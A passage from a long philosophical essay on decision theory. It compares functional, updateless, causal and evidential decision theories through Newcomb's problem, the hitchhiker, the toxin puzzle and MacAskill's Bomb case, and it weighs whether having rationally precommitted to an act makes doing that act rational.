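A plan-choosing agent will also carry out threats of her own. In the nuclear case, where B attacks one time in a hundred even if A is certain to retaliate, the plan to retaliate is worth $0.01 \times (-110) = -1.1$ to A, while the plan to do nothing is worth $-100$. So A retaliates if the attack comes, although this only makes things worse for her. Game theorists usually exclude such plans by requiring a plan to be the best way to continue from every point, including points it was meant to prevent. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes dropping that requirement as part of the idea of UDT.

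Yudkowsky and Soares also apply FDT to self-control. Suppose getting fit is worth \$1,000,000 to someone and takes a few dozen gym visits, while skipping a visit is worth \$1,000. A CDT agent skips today's visit, because going is neither necessary nor sufficient for her later selves to go. An FDT agent sees that she will face the same decision next week. If nothing relevant differs between the two occasions, she will decide the same way on both, so she goes. She needs no forfeit or contract unless next week's decision will depend on something that is absent today, because then she can't count on deciding the same way both times.

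Dai's later rule also works for the absent-minded driver once he is on the road. The two exits look the same to him, so the rule receives the same input at both, and his plan is a single probability $p$ of continuing. At either exit he maximises $4p - 3p^2$, as he did in the bar, and again gets $p = 2/3$. He doesn't need to work out which exit he has reached, so he gains nothing from fitting his car with a gadget that commits him to the plan.

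### How to suppose, and what to take as given

FDT departs from CDT in two ways at once. The agent changes what she supposes when she considers an option, and she stops taking her observations as given. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* separates these changes by adding the agent's decision rule to the graph as a variable of its own. For Newcomb's problem, a simplified graph looks like this:

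```
decision rule ──→ forecast ──→ contents of box B ──→ winnings
decision rule ──→ act ──→ winnings
```

An EDT agent conditions on her act, which is evidence about her rule and therefore about the forecast. A CDT agent treats her act as an intervention from outside the graph, which removes the arrow from her rule to her act. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule itself, which changes both the act and the forecast.

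If the boxes are transparent, the graph needs another arrow, from the contents to the act. EDT and CDT agents treat the contents as given, so they take both boxes. The FDT agent doesn't, so changing her rule still changes what she expects to find in the box.

An agent can combine any of three ways of supposing that she takes an option with either of two ways of treating observations. She can condition on the option, set it in an ordinary causal graph, or set it in a *logical* graph, where changing a procedure's output changes it wherever the procedure runs. She can judge acts given what she has observed (an "updateful" theory) or judge rules without taking the observation as given (an "updateless" one). In the table, $A$ is the act, $S$ the rule and $o$ the observation.

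| Theory | What it maximises | Opaque box | Transparent boxes, both full | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid A, o]$ | Only box B | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(A), o]$ | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(A), o]$, logical graph | Only box B | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid S]$ | Only box B | Only box B | Cooperate |
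| Updateless CDT | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(S)]$ | Only box B | Only box B | Defect |
| FDT | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(S)]$, logical graph | Only box B | Only box B | Cooperate |

In the transparent-boxes column, the answer depends only on whether the agent takes her observation as given. The hitchhiker's problem has the same structure, so the three updateless theories lead her to pay and the other three don't. An agent who thinks about causes in the ordinary way can therefore pay the driver, if she evaluates rules and her evaluation includes the worlds in which he left her behind. Her rule is one of the physical causes of his forecast, since it affects what he reads in her face.

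*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* reports that, with transparent boxes, an ordinary CDT or EDT agent can expect \$11,000. If she could bind herself to take only box B when she finds it full, she could expect \$990,010. An updateless agent can expect the same \$990,010 without binding herself.

The twin prisoner's dilemma differs from cases with a predictor because no one forecasts either twin's choice. The twins share the same source code, which in an ordinary causal graph is a common cause of their two rules. Changing one twin's rule doesn't change the other's, so an updateless CDT agent still defects. To cooperate, she has to condition on her rule or use a logical graph.

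Sometimes a change in either respect is enough. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a predictor knows whether the agent's house has termites that will cost her \$1,000,000. He sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is free of termites and she will pay him \$1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent who receives it pays, because her paying would show that the house has no termites. Before any letter came, she would have bound herself to refuse. If the chance of termites is $p$, the plan of paying costs $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000(1-p)$ on average and the plan of refusing costs $1{,}000{,}000p$. She no longer needs to bind herself if she stops taking the letter as given, or if she stops treating her payment as evidence about termites. A CDT agent refuses because paying won't remove any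 termites.

### Updateless and resolute agents

A resolute hitchhiker and an updateless one both hand over the money, but the resolute hitchhiker pays because she decided to in the desert. If she was unconscious when the driver found her, and learns in the city that he judged her character from her face, she has no resolution to keep. The updateless hitchhiker still pays in that case, because she works out at the cash machine which plan would have been best and carries out her part of it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* makes the same point about an agent who faces two full boxes without having committed to anything.

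A resolute chooser's choice also depends on when she plans. Suppose she judges plans by what adopting them will cause, and first hears of Newcomb's problem after the predictor has left. The best plan she can then adopt is to take both boxes, and she will stick to it. An updateless CDT agent takes only box B, however late she hears of the problem, because she evaluates her rule as one that was already there for the predictor to examine.

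The updateless agent does not need a past decision, and neither does the agent in Machina's theory, who leaves the switch at X even if she never made a plan. The two agents look back for different reasons. Machina's agent cares about risks she has run and survived, so what might have happened affects how much she values the prizes still on offer. The updateless agent can value prizes in the ordinary way and maximise expected utility. She looks back because her output affects what happens in the other branches.

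An updateless agent doesn't rely on an earlier decision, so she escapes the objection that nobody can create a reason merely by deciding. But she has to defend judging her options by beliefs she no longer holds, and she can't point to a decision she made when she held them, as a resolute chooser can.

### Paying not to know

An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in front of transparent boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a flaw. They argue that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, because information is a tool, and if she expects to hear lies, she can disregard them when she decides. They write that FDT agents don't assign negative expected value to information.

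Suppose the predictor is just as accurate when the agent is blindfolded. An EDT agent who can see expects \$11,000. Blindfolded, she would take only box B and expect \$990,000, so the blindfold is worth up to \$979,000 to her. An FDT agent would expect to lose \$10 by wearing one, because with her eyes open she can take the \$1,000 on the one occasion in a hundred when the predictor has wrongly left box B empty.

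Good's theorem relies on an agent who looks at the evidence still being able to follow any plan open to one who doesn't. But the theorem also assumes that the agent will reach the best plan by taking the best act at each point, and that assumption fails when a predictor responds to the plan. An updateless agent picks the best plan directly, so looking at the evidence can't leave her worse off.

The argument assumes that each plan has the same value whether or not the agent looks. That assumption fails for the buyer who alerted the seller by consulting an expert about a painting. An FDT agent in her place would also rather not ask, because the seller responds to the asking. So the claim that FDT agents never assign information negative value needs a qualification. They can do so, but never merely because of how they themselves will use the information.

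A defender of EDT can reply that an agent who buys a blindfold doesn't contradict Good's theorem. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely much on the theorem. They say they would plausibly endorse blinding oneself if it were important for getting more utility. They object to the blindfold because an FDT agent does as well or better without it.

### Supposing what can't happen

To choose between two outputs, an agent has to consider what would follow from each, but her procedure can return only one of them. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* illustrates the difficulty with an optimal decision function $f$ and a problem $x$ whose only best act is $b$. Then $f(x) = b$, and $f(x)$ could no more equal another act $c$ than 6288 + 1048 could equal 7337. Yet the agent must ask what would happen if $f(x) = c$ to find out that $b$ is better.

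Yudkowsky accepts that nearly every world a timeless agent pictures while deciding is logically impossible, but she doesn't know which ones are because she hasn't finished the calculation that settles it. He thinks a CDT agent is worse off because she pictures worlds she could know to be impossible, in which two runs of the same computation give different answers. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent in a deterministic universe also has a problem similar to the timeless agent's, because only one physical act is open to her.

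These replies show that supposing the impossible needn't be absurd, but not what else the agent should change when she does it. For physical acts, the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to draw a causal graph from observation and experiment and how to calculate the effects of a change from it. Nobody had done the same for the outputs of functions when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, and they called this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula takes the graph of dependencies as given. Dai likewise assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply the probabilities, and McAllister leaves the subroutine as an unexplained function $M$.

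Yudkowsky and Soares consider one way to avoid the impossible supposition. The agent could ask what would happen if she used some other decision function $f_n$, which she might really have used, and then imitate the one with the best outcome. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function she does use. To get the right answer, she must imagine a world in which everyone who predicts her actual function predicts as if it behaved like $f_n$, which requires the same impossible supposition.

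The missing theory does little harm in the standard examples, because whoever sets up the problem can draw the arrow from the agent's function to the forecast by hand. It matters more when the agent has to work out what depends on her. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* compares how agents could learn the probabilities they need. An EDT agent could watch similar agents face the same problem and record how they fared. A CDT agent could run an experiment that assigned acts to such agents at random, in a way no predictor could foresee. There is no known procedure, even in principle, by which an FDT agent could learn the probabilities it needs.

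The paper suggests updateless EDT as an adequate substitute. It leads to the same choices as FDT on all the problems in the table, and it needs only correlations between agents' rules and their results. According to the paper, the two seem to lead to different choices only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

But conditioning fails when an agent is already certain of what she will do. If she is certain that she will take a \$1 bill, she can't condition on taking the \$100 bill beside it, because probabilities conditional on an event with probability zero are undefined. Similarly, an updateless EDT agent who is already certain of her own rule can't condition on following any other rule. She must stay a little unsure of what she will do in order to compare her options.

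### Knowing who is predicting

The agent also has to distinguish a predictor from something that merely correlates with her choice. A driver might take 99% of payers and 1% of refusers because he reads each passenger's intentions. He might also get those results by picking up people from one town, where nearly everyone happens to pay. In the second case his decision doesn't depend on her procedure, and an FDT agent who knew this would keep her money.

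She needn't be sure that he can read her, however. Suppose she gives probability $w$ to his reading her with 99% accuracy, and thinks her chance of a lift otherwise doesn't depend on whether she would pay. A disposition to pay then gains her $0.98 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times w = 980{,}000w$ and costs her at most 1,000, so it is worth having if $w$ is more than about one in a thousand. Yudkowsky allows for this sort of doubt by adding a variable to the graph for which computation the predictor is running.

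With lower stakes or less reliable judges, she would need a better estimate of $w$, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for making one. They observe that people can, to some extent, notice when others are predicting them and think about what follows, which shows that workable rules of thumb exist. A precommitment device relies less on this ability. Column can show Row that she has disabled one of her moves, and needn't wonder whether he could have worked out what she would do.

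In January 2025, *Updateless Decision Theory* still described uncertainty about logical facts, including facts about an agent's own outputs, as not properly formalised, and said that much UDT research focused on it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the related question of when an agent that could change its own way of deciding would keep it. Earlier researchers had mostly examined agents that must prove an action meets some criterion before taking it. Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, was an obstacle for those agents. Demski and colleagues instead sketch basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, covering several versions of UDT. These results bear on whether an updateless agent would remain updateless, but they don't by themselves supply the agent's graph of logical dependencies or show it which of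 the people it meets are predicting it.

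## Does "I would have precommitted to it" give a reason to do it now?

An updateless hitchhiker pays at the cash machine because paying belongs to the plan she would have bound herself to in the desert. A short argument defends her:

1. In the desert, it was rational for her to bind herself to pay.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to do that act when the time comes.
3. So it is rational for her to pay.

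Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, since CDT and EDT agents would both buy a device that made them pay. If no device was on sale, we can restate the premise as the claim that it would have been rational for the agent to bind herself if she had been able to. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about the second premise.

That premise is harmless in a case like the baker's, where the act she would bind herself to is also the best act on the morning of the fair. It matters only when binding has effects of its own, such as getting the agent a lift to the city, and the act itself only leaves the agent worse off.

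### Gauthier's defence of the second premise

David Gauthier defended a version of the premise in a 1984 article on nuclear deterrence. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) sets out Gauthier's reasoning. Intending to retaliate has the best expected results, because it will probably prevent an attack, so the intention is rational. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. So if the attack comes anyway, retaliating must be rational too, although it only adds to the harm. *Inheritance Principle* is MacIntosh's name for the idea that an act inherits its rationality from the intention or disposition behind it. We usually reason the other way round, and call an intention rational because the act is.

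Kavka used the same link between intention and act to reach the opposite conclusion from Gauthier. He argued that retaliating is irrational, so nobody can rationally intend it. We can't tell from the link alone which of them is right. MacIntosh adds that Gauthier's version looks like wishful thinking, since a nation's safety might depend on retaliation being rational, but that wouldn't make it rational.

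Gauthier's main reason for starting from the intention was that agents who do so fare better. In *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, Mintoff (1993) explains Gauthier's distinction between straightforward and constrained maximisers. A *straightforward maximiser* keeps an agreement only if keeping it has the highest expected value. A *constrained maximiser* is disposed to keep agreements for their own sake when she expects enough cooperation from others to gain by it. In McClennen's game, Column gets 2 if Row knows she is a straightforward maximiser. If he knows she is a constrained maximiser who has agreed to play No-U, he plays No-D and she gets 3.

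In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) defends the same link between rationality and success. He objects that standard theories lead us to expect that rational agents will quite often do worse than they would if they were irrational. He thinks such theories have become disconnected from the goals of practical reasoning. In his view, agents should follow the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning, even if another option now looks best.

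Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would pay for a device that bound her to take only box B, while an agent who predictably takes only that box gets the same benefit without paying. Defenders of CDT answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a predictor could reward a bad method of choosing, for example by giving money only to people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. That wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to choose. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act she expects, regardless of how the agent decides on it, so any agent can win the million by predictably taking one box.

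So people who act as if they were bound do better than people who don't. A critic can accept this and still deny the second premise, because the hitchhiker at the cash machine already has her reward.

### Parfit and rational irrationality

Derek Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. He then says that he loves his children and that the robber should therefore kill them. Threats don't work on someone in this state, so the robber no longer has a reason to make them. It was rational for the man to take the drug, but what he says and does under its influence is still irrational.

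This case is a counterexample to the second premise as it stands. The man rationally fixed his later behaviour, but that behaviour isn't rational. A defender has to restrict the premise to acts that an agent chooses, while thinking clearly, as part of a plan. The restricted premise would cover the hitchhiker's payment but not the drugged man's ravings.

Parfit wouldn't accept the restricted premise either. In his reply to Gauthier, Parfit (2001) notes that Gauthier calls acting morally rational in self-interested terms while conceding that it may be worse for us and that we may know this. On the standard self-interest theory, an act is rational if it maximises the agent's expected benefit, so Gauthier has to revise the theory to reach his conclusion. Someone who keeps the standard theory can say that the hitchhiker was rational to become a person who pays, but that this led her to act irrationally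 by paying.

In *Gauthier on Deterrence*, Mark Vorobej found a difficulty within Gauthier's own theory. Gauthier holds that an act is rational if it expresses the best disposition to have, but which disposition is best can change over time. A disposition to retaliate is best before an attack. Once the attack has happened, the nation would do better with a disposition not to retaliate, so by Gauthier's standard it should drop the old disposition and not retaliate. Gauthier answered that the nation had already allowed for the chance of failure when it chose to be retaliatory, so reopening the question counts the same loss twice. MacIntosh rejects this answer because the disposition could still deter the enemy when the nation first chose it, but can't after the attack.

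Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adopted a narrower test. An agent should carry out a plan only if she does better by carrying it out than she would have done if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan to pay passes this test because it leaves her \$1,000 poorer but alive. Retaliating after a failed threat does not pass, since the nation in the earlier example loses 100 in the attack and another 10 by retaliating, and would have lost only the 100 if it had never made the threat. The new test gives a sensible answer after an attack, but it gives up the deterrence that the 1984 argument was meant to secure, because a rival who knows that the nation reasons this way has no reason to fear its threats. Gauthier also needs to explain why the hitchhiker should pay when keeping the money is now better for her than either paying or never having planned to pay.

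### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) introduced a case in which the reward depends only on an intention. An eccentric billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that will make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her \$1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will reliably detect whether she has this intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in her account hours before the time to drink it.

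She would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, and at first she thinks she can avoid even that by intending to drink, collecting the money and then changing her mind. But if she plans to change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink. Her son suggests that she bind herself by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, or by signing a contract that would give everything she owns to the political party she likes least. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's terms rule out such incentives, along with hypnosis and arranging to forget the facts. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink the toxin.

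Kavka doubts that this will work. As in his deterrence case, an intention has to rest on reasons for the act, and this woman has strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. He compares intending to believing, since offering someone money to believe something gives her no evidence that it is true. If intentions were commands people gave themselves, she could simply issue one at midnight.

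According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that an ordinary rational person couldn't form the intention to drink the toxin simply by deciding to. Gauthier and McClennen are the most prominent dissenters. If the second premise of the argument from precommitment is true, they can explain how she could win the money. Drinking would be rational because she would have bound herself to drink if the terms had allowed it. She can see this tonight, so nothing would prevent her from intending to drink.

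Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, reconstructs Gauthier's reasoning as a comparison between two courses of action. The agent can intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, which brings her a million dollars and a day of pain, or she can do neither and get no money and no pain. The first course is better for her, and she can follow it only if she believes she will drink. So Gauthier thinks she should drink when the afternoon comes, provided nothing unforeseen has happened.

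The comparison leaves out a still better outcome, which is to have intended to drink and then not drink. She can't aim at that outcome tonight, but by noon tomorrow, if she has managed to form the intention, she only has to leave the vial alone. Levy raises the related objection that Gauthier treats drinking as rational just because intending to drink is rational. The intention is rational because it wins the prize, but the drinking itself gains her nothing.

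Levy also considers whether the agent's intention to drink the toxin might be a promise to herself, which she would have to keep. He replies that she made the promise only to get rich, and she is now rich. If the promise matters because it serves her interests, she should skip the toxin, because that serves them better. He concludes that Gauthier hasn't ruled out Parfit's possibility that it would be rational to acquire an intention but irrational to act on it.

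Michael Bratman gives plans more authority than Kavka does and less than Gauthier does. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman argues that people need plans because they have limited time for reasoning, and because they can't organise their lives or work with others unless they can predict what they will do. Someone who reconsidered her plans whenever she had to act would lose these benefits. But Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman thinks always sticking to a plan is too rigid, while always following one's latest ranking of the options gives no protection against temptation.

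He therefore adds a *no-regret condition*, which lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare divide into two parts. A planner should stick to her resolution if, at the end of the plan, she would be glad she had and would regret it if she hadn't. The agent with present bias meets both parts, since on day 11 she will be glad if she waited for the \$150 and will regret it if she took the \$100. The woman with the vial meets neither, since she will spend the evening in pain and gain nothing if she drinks, and will have no regrets if she doesn't. So she shouldn't drink, and since she can foresee this, she can't intend to.

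The same condition implies that the hitchhiker should keep her money. Once she is home, she will be alive whether or not she paid, and \$1,000 richer if she didn't. Bratman's account supports keeping a resolution against a passing temptation, but it doesn't support the second premise when the agent already has the benefit.

### Carrying out a plan without deciding

The word "do" in the second premise can mean either choosing an act or merely going through with it. Schwarz grants, for the sake of argument, that ideally rational agents who know about Newcomb's problem in advance would bind themselves to take only box B. But a bound agent has nothing left to decide, so he thinks a rational agent might end up taking only box B, although no agent can rationally decide to.

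MacIntosh makes a similar distinction between arranging for something and doing it. If the billionaire changed his offer to a million dollars for drinking the toxin right now, anyone who thought the money worth a day's illness could intend to drink it. In the same way, a nation that can't rationally intend to retaliate can rationally switch on an automatic retaliation system. In another of his examples, a poisoner puts a slow poison in someone's soup and later repents, but there is no antidote. The poisoner killed the victim freely, but didn't choose the killing after the soup was eaten.

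This weakens the second premise considerably. Binding is attractive because it removes a later decision, so we can infer little from the rationality of binding oneself about how to make that decision if it remains open. An updateless agent does decide at the cash machine, so she needs an argument that her way of deciding is right, separate from the argument for buying a device.

### The Binding Principle

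Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne reject the second premise and accept that an agent like Eve, who can't bind herself, may rationally make choices that lead to disaster. They write that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind," and they don't regard this as a fault in Eve or in decision theory.

Meacham generalizes this as the *Binding Principle*. If a decision theory has a counterintuitive result that arises only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. By agents who can bind themselves, he means agents with extra options: at every point of choice, they can pick any strategy and go straight to the outcome it would have led to. Extra willpower wouldn't be enough, because an agent who always follows standard decision theory would never use it to depart from that theory.

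The principle would change several other debates. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. One reply is that EDT agents, who do well in that problem, can also end up poor in other cases. Meacham discusses an example from Arntzenius in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game.

| Bet | If it wins | If it loses |
|---|---|---|
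| Yankees | +\$1 | −\$2 |
| Red Sox | +\$2 | −\$1 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she is going to win it. A CDT agent ignores the prediction, since it doesn't affect the game, and backs the Yankees. She expects to make $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.7$ dollars a game, or \$7 over the series. An EDT agent backs the Red Sox whatever she hears, because with that bet she wins \$2 instead of \$1 if she is going to win, and loses \$1 instead of \$2 if she is going to lose. She expects to lose \$7 over the series.

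If she could bind herself before hearing the predictions, she would back the Yankees every time, so by the Binding Principle her losses do not count against EDT. The principle does not excuse CDT's losses in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born. Nothing the agent does can cause a better forecast, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and ends up with \$1,000 even if she can bind herself. Arntzenius and his colleagues were defending both forms of standard decision theory, but their principle favours EDT in this dispute.

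The Binding Principle helps CDT in other cases. Suppose a man stands in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. Death is waiting for him in one of the cities, chosen using a very reliable prediction of where the man will go. Each step towards Damascus makes the man more confident that Death is there, so he turns towards Aleppo, and soon he has the same reason to turn back. If he follows CDT, he can foresee that he will spend hours dithering, thirsty and tired, and he will do it anyway. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk there. According to the Binding Principle, the wasted hours show only that he lacks the useful ability to bind himself.

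Meacham thinks the principle is wrong. He compares it to trying to excuse CDT on the grounds that the man would do better if he could toss a coin that Death couldn't predict, which would give him an even chance of surviving. But having the coin would put him in a different situation, and the question was what he should do without it. Omniscience would also help him greatly, but nobody thinks a theory may therefore give bad advice to everyone who isn't omniscient.

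It would be a fair excuse if no theory could do better for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham answers with a theory that does. His *cohesive decision theory* ranks each complete strategy $s$ by

$$\mathrm{CoEU}(s) = \sum_w c_0(w : s)\, u_0(w),$$

where $u_0$ gives the agent's initial utilities and $c_0(w : s)$ is the initial probability of world $w$ on the supposition that she follows $s$. She then does what the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. In effect, she takes the acts she would have wanted to bind herself to, and she needn't have made any plan or have any special willpower. Eve can stop after a finite number of pieces.

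Schwarz accepts Meacham's comparison between binding and randomising, but he thinks ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise, so he readily accepts that they need to be able to bind themselves too. This view works better as a theory of ideal agents than as advice to people who can't do either.

Meacham is right that bad advice isn't excused by the fact that it would have been good advice for someone with more options. But this doesn't show that CDT gives the hitchhiker bad advice at the cash machine. If someone who is already safe should keep the money, CDT's advice needs no excuse. Meacham supports his own theory, cohesive decision theory, by its verdicts on cases, and he admits that some of these are odd. For example, the theory tells an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar to go there, even though she expects to start drinking if she does, because her best strategy would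 be to go and stay sober.

### The Bomb case

We can judge the second premise by its verdict in a case where acting on it is very harmful. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes one. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs \$100. A long-dead predictor put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so had put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

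An FDT agent takes Left. Let $L$ be how bad burning to death is for her, in dollars. Before the forecast, if she is disposed to take Left even when she sees a bomb, her expected loss is $10^{-24}L$, because the predictor will almost certainly foresee this and leave the box empty. If she is disposed to take Right, her expected loss is almost exactly \$100. Left is therefore the better plan unless $L$ is more than $10^{26}$ dollars. If $L$ is \$1,000,000, the figure used for the hitchhiker's death, the expected loss from Left is only $10^{-18}$ dollars. So the first premise of the argument from precommitment is clearly true, and if the second is also true, she should take Left even though she sees the bomb.

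MacAskill finds this absurd. CDT and EDT agents both pay the \$100 and live. He thinks any decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain what each of her options will bring should choose the one with the highest utility. FDT violates this principle because it recommends the worse box to an agent who knows what each box will bring.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) replies that an agent disposed to take Left will practically never see a bomb there. In all but one of a trillion trillion cases, she keeps both her life and her \$100. Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's essay, compares the agent with a gambler who has just lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The gambler may regret the bet, but it was still a good one. Demski thinks we should judge a choice by its expected utility under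 the probabilities that define the problem, which MacAskill's own description gives.

MacAskill objects to that standard with the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since found that she prefers hummus. Surely she shouldn't order avocado just because it was the better choice by her earlier beliefs. Demski rightly answers that the best plan by those beliefs was to order whichever she turned out to prefer, so following it now means ordering hummus.

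The comparison with the gambler is weaker because he has already lost and has nothing left to decide, while the agent in front of the bomb can still save her life for \$100. The FDT agent picks the box herself. If she had instead set a machine to pick for her before she looked, and it was now reaching for Left, she would be like the gambler and could say that she had been very unlucky.

Some of MacAskill's readers asked how the predictor made her forecast. If the predictor simulated the agent looking at a bomb, the agent can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. One commenter said that a selfish agent would still take Right, since her choice makes no difference to her if she is a simulation and saves her life if she isn't. Another replied that even this agent would have wanted to bind herself to take Left before she opened her eyes. The first commenter agreed, but said the agent could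 point out that she hadn't in fact bound herself, and admitted to having no reply to that.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* refines the example so that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and taking Right means she spends a few hours cleaning up glitter. The paper proposes, as a compromise, that people become agents who would take Left while calling the act irrational. This keeps the first premise and gives up the second.

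MacAskill's own view is similar, though he thinks the agent should take Right. He thinks we can assess acts, characters and rules separately, each by its consequences. A utilitarian, for example, might say that the best sort of person sometimes does the wrong thing. So it can be rational to be someone who pays rescuers, even though paying one is irrational. He adds that when Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT gets the most utility, they sometimes mean that the theory recommends the best acts and sometimes that people who follow it do better over their lives.

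The second premise treats the hitchhiker and the last woman in the universe alike, so anyone who wants the hitchhiker to pay and the woman to live needs a different principle. Gauthier's 1994 test distinguishes the two cases. The hitchhiker is better off paying than if she had never been disposed to pay, since she would then have died in the desert. The woman, who can see the bomb, is far worse off taking Left than if she had never been disposed to take it. An agent who followed this test would lose \$100 to a predictor who knew it, which seems a small price.

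### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh thinks that Gauthier and his critics both falsely assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed. Before any attack, a nation that wants only to minimise harm would best serve that aim by changing its preferences. It should come to want to minimise harm unless an enemy attacks, and to want retaliation above all if one does. Its enemy can see that it would then retaliate, and so holds back. If the enemy attacks anyway, retaliating best serves the nation's new preferences. MacIntosh can therefore keep the orthodox view that a rational act best serves the agent's current preferences.

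Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis had considered and rejected a similar idea, because a new desire to retaliate might conflict with everything else the agent cares about, and then she should resist it. MacIntosh replies that she must revise her whole preference ranking, so that after an attack nothing outweighs retaliation. She would then have no reason to change back, because she would judge that change by her new preferences.

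MacIntosh describes a case in which you can satisfy a preference by giving it up. Someone will give you a thing you badly want, but only if you come to want badly not to have it. You have a reason to stop wanting it if you only want to own it, but not if you also want to enjoy owning it. He points out that people often want things they won't be there to enjoy, as when they leave money to their families in a will.

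The hitchhiker could use this method in the desert. If she came to care more about repaying her rescuer than about \$1,000, she would pay at the cash machine without appealing to what she would once have bound herself to do. But she would have to be able to change her preferences at will, and to do so before the driver read her face. Changing them in advance to fix a later choice is itself a form of precommitment. If she was unconscious when he found her and arrives in the city with her old preferences, MacIntosh's proposal gives her no reason to pay.

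## Does dynamic inconsistency show that a decision rule fails?

A hitchhiker who follows CDT judges in the desert that paying is the best plan, then refuses to pay in the city, even though her preferences haven't changed. Critics of CDT see this as a fault in the rule. Yudkowsky has compared a verdict that changes with time to a sum that changes with place, as if two and two made four in Dallas and three in Minneapolis. He thinks a sound rule should give an agent the same answer on Monday and Tuesday if she has the same information and goals on both days.

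A defender of CDT can agree and still deny that Newcomb's problem is a case of this kind. The answer to "two plus the number of coins in the jar" changes whenever someone adds a coin. Similarly, CDT evaluates an act by what it would cause, and that changes when the predictor makes her forecast. So the critic needs a way to tell a fault in the rule from a change in the question it answers.

### Yudkowsky's test

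Yudkowsky calls a problem *time-invariant* if the outcome of doing a given act at a given time doesn't depend on when the agent decided to do it, leaving aside the cost of any commitment. He suggests that an agent who pays to decide early in such a problem is dynamically inconsistent. In other problems, paying may be sensible.

McClennen's game is not necessarily time-invariant. If Row trusts Column only when she shows him a commitment device, Column does better by committing visibly than by privately deciding to play No-U. She buys the device to be believed, so under the test, buying it does not count against her decision rule.

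Newcomb's predictor, however, foresees late decisions as well as early ones. Agents who take only box B find a million dollars in it 99 times out of 100, whether they bound themselves in advance or first thought about the choice when they saw the boxes. The CDT agent who would pay up to \$979,000 for a device to bind itself fails the test, because other agents get the same result without paying.

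EDT passes in that case but fails in the ice-cream experiment, which Yudkowsky calls *Newcomb's Soda*. The EDT agent would pay to bind herself to vanilla before drinking the soda, but would choose chocolate if she were still free to choose afterwards. Yet vanilla earns her the same extra \$1,000 whether she decides on it before or after drinking.

Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. Three would take only box B and one would take both boxes. All four chose vanilla, though one first said chocolate. Four people prove little, as he says, but the three who would take only box B gave a pair of answers that neither CDT nor EDT gives, and that agents following either theory would bind themselves to in advance.

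The causal decision theorist replies that an agent who commits before the forecast causes the box to be full, while one who decides afterwards to take only box B merely receives the million. A defender of EDT can make a parallel reply about the soda, since choosing vanilla is bad news only after the agent has drunk the soda. Yudkowsky thinks the two replies either both succeed or both fail. If the appeal to news fails because the outcomes are the same, the appeal to causes should fail for the same reason. But he admits he hasn't yet shown that only outcomes matter, so he doesn't press the charge against CDT further at this point.

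He is right to hold back. The test compares agents who decided early with agents who decided late, and the two groups do equally well. But a CDT agent in front of the boxes wants to know how she would do if she took both, with their contents as they are, and the test doesn't measure that. It does help sort the cases, because it separates agents who pay to be believed from agents who pay to be restrained.

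### Inconsistency as a normal feature of some situations

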